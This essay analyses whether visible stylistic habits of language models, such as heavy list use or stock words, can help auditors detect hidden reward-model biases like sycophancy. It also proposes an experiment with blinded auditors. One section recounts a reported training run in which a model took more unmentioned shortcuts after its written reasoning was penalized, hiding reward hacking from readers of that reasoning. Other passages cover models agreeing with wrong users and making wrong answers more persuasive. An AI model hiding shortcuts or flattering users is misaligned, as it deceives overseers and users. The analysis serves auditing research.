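The two rewards for questions also provide a rough test of whether careless raters are a shared cause. If careless raters were the main problem, the reward from careful evaluators should have done less damage than the one from anonymous voters. But the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points with the careful evaluators' reward and by 23.5 with the voters'. A weak reward model or hard optimization, which both versions could have shared, seems the better explanation.

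Chatbot Arena votes show that one source of preferences can carry both the visible and the hidden bias in the fifth premise. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the winning answers more often contained bold type and lists, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward learned from such votes made wrong answers more convincing. But the careful evaluators' reward increased the persuasiveness of wrong answers just as much, and nobody measured whether it favoured bold type. These results therefore do not show that the visible bias predicts the hidden one.

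### Why a common habit says little

Even if hidden biases and visible habits are correlated, a habit that nearly every model has does little to distinguish the biased models from the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a certain hidden bias, and that 90% of the biased models and 80% of the others use lists heavily. Among 1,000 models, 180 of the 200 biased ones and 640 of the 800 others would have the habit. Of those 820 models, 22% are biased, so seeing the habit would raise an auditor's estimate that a model is biased only from 20% to 22%.

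The absence of the habit would be more informative, because only 20 of the 180 models that don't favour lists (11%) have the hidden bias.

Checking for more habits helps less than one might expect. If five habits all had these rates and were independent, a model with all five would have a 31% chance of the hidden bias. But real habits are not independent. Models that use many lists also tend to use a lot of bold type, so observing the second habit adds little information.

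A rarer habit could be much more useful. If it occurred in 30% of biased models and 5% of the others, 60 biased and 40 unbiased models out of 1,000 would have it, and seeing it would raise the chance that a model is biased from 20% to 60%. This is a reason to pay more attention to goblins or a yellow tint than to lists. However, nobody knows the real rates for any habit. Estimating them would require a large set of models whose hidden biases had been measured, and the leading companies' reward models are not open to that kind of measurement.

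### What happens when the habit disappears

Developers tend to remove habits that people complain about, sometimes without changing the reward. OpenAI, for example, instructed its coding agent not to mention goblins. Such an instruction would leave a hidden bias in the reward intact while removing the habit that could have alerted outsiders to it. In the invented example, the absence of lists lowered the chance of a hidden bias from 20% to 11%. If every developer suppressed lists whether or not its reward was sound, the absence of lists would leave the chance at 20%.

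Training against a visible habit can also fix only that habit. Several research groups have developed training methods that preserve variety, which they usually measure by wording and embedding distance. Story openings and emotional arcs still narrowed under such methods. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tentatively attributes this to training that exploited and amplified implicit signals in the preferences. If so, the methods preserved the kinds of variety that researchers measured, while the reward continued to narrow others.

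Narrowing is sometimes easier to reduce. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) presents a way to anchor the meaning of a model's outputs during post-training. For stories, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety of meaning between a small base model and its tuned version, without hurting performance on standard tests. The two results are compatible, because stories could differ widely in meaning and still open in the same way.

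Variety of form and variety of content can even move in opposite directions, and which of them falls differs between studies. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stories became more alike in meaning as their wording grew more varied, although the stories remained logically distinct from one another. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports that preference tuning made sentence structure less varied but left the content as varied as before. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model whose style has become more varied has also recovered its range of ideas.

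Openings and emotional arcs, however, are matters of style, not hidden biases such as flattery or unfair treatment. Reward models provide a closer comparison. Some newer ones no longer favour long answers, but all five models in *One Bias After Another* still sometimes favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong. Correcting the visible bias had not removed the hidden one, as one would expect if neither caused the other, even if they shared a cause.

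#### An analogy from written reasoning

A case from Google shows how removing a visible sign of a problem can make the problem harder to detect. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, Google accidentally extended a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

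In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics that go with shortcuts. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less.

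If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving.

The analogy has limits. Written reasoning can describe a shortcut outright, so hiding the reasoning destroys much better evidence than removing a goblin, which doesn't describe anything about the reward. The incentives also differ. The model in Google's run still gained from the shortcuts, but a model no longer gains from a faulty reward once its developer has deleted it. The analogy fits best when a developer penalizes a habit and leaves the reward that produced it in place.

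### An experiment that could settle the question

No study has yet measured how well people can predict a model's hidden bias from a visible habit. An experiment could use small open models, since it would need many models but wouldn't need them to be highly capable.

The researchers would train, say, 120 chatbots from the same starting model. The visible habit could be using the word "nuanced", and the hidden bias could be agreeing with users who are wrong. For a third of the chatbots, the reward would favour "nuanced". Another third would learn the word only from SFT examples, with a reward that is neutral about it, and the researchers would adjust the examples until both groups used it equally often. The rest would not have the habit. Within each third, the reward would favour agreement for half of the chatbots and be neutral for the other half, which would put 20 chatbots in each combination.

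| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| "Nuanced" from the reward or no habit, agreement not rewarded | Rewarding the visible habit makes agreement more common |
| "Nuanced" from the reward or from SFT, agreement not rewarded | The origin of the habit matters, and not just its presence |
| "Nuanced" from the reward or no habit, agreement rewarded | The visible bias strengthens or weakens the hidden one |

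Half of the chatbots in every combination should also train on documents that describe the word "nuanced" and agreement as things reward models score highly. Anthropic's held-out effect nearly vanished without such documents, so comparing the two halves would help show whether spread ever occurs without them.

Auditors who don't know how a chatbot was made would then read its answers to ordinary requests, none of which invites it to agree with a mistake. They would estimate the probability that it agrees with wrong users unusually often, which the researchers would measure separately. A second group would read the same answers with "nuanced" replaced by other words. The score could be the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the chatbot is unusually agreeable and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. If half of the chatbots are unusually agreeable,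 someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the auditors who see the habit score no better than those who don't, seeing it did not help them predict the agreeableness.

This design can detect spread but not a shared cause. The researchers decide how often the two biases occur together, so the experiment can't measure how often they do so in practice. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had identified deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly, and it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

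A second part of the experiment would therefore study biases that arise without being planted. The researchers would collect comparisons from raters with plenty of time and from raters in a hurry, train large and small reward models on each set, and train chatbots against them with high and low values of β. They would then use counterfactual pairs to measure how much more each reward model favored lists, stock words and agreement than people do. If hurried ratings increased this excess for both stock words and agreement, carelessness would be a shared cause. If smaller reward models had more of every bias, a weak reward model would be another. The blinded auditors could repeat their task on these chatbots to test whether any such connection is strong enough to be useful.

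Neglect is harder to study in a laboratory because it concerns companies, not models. Testing it would take a record of which developers released models with obvious mannerisms and which of those developers later turned out to have missed something more serious. OpenAI would appear in that record at least twice, for the goblins and for the sycophancy, but it has published more about its mistakes than most developers. A developer that investigates and reports its failures will look more careless than one that keeps quiet.
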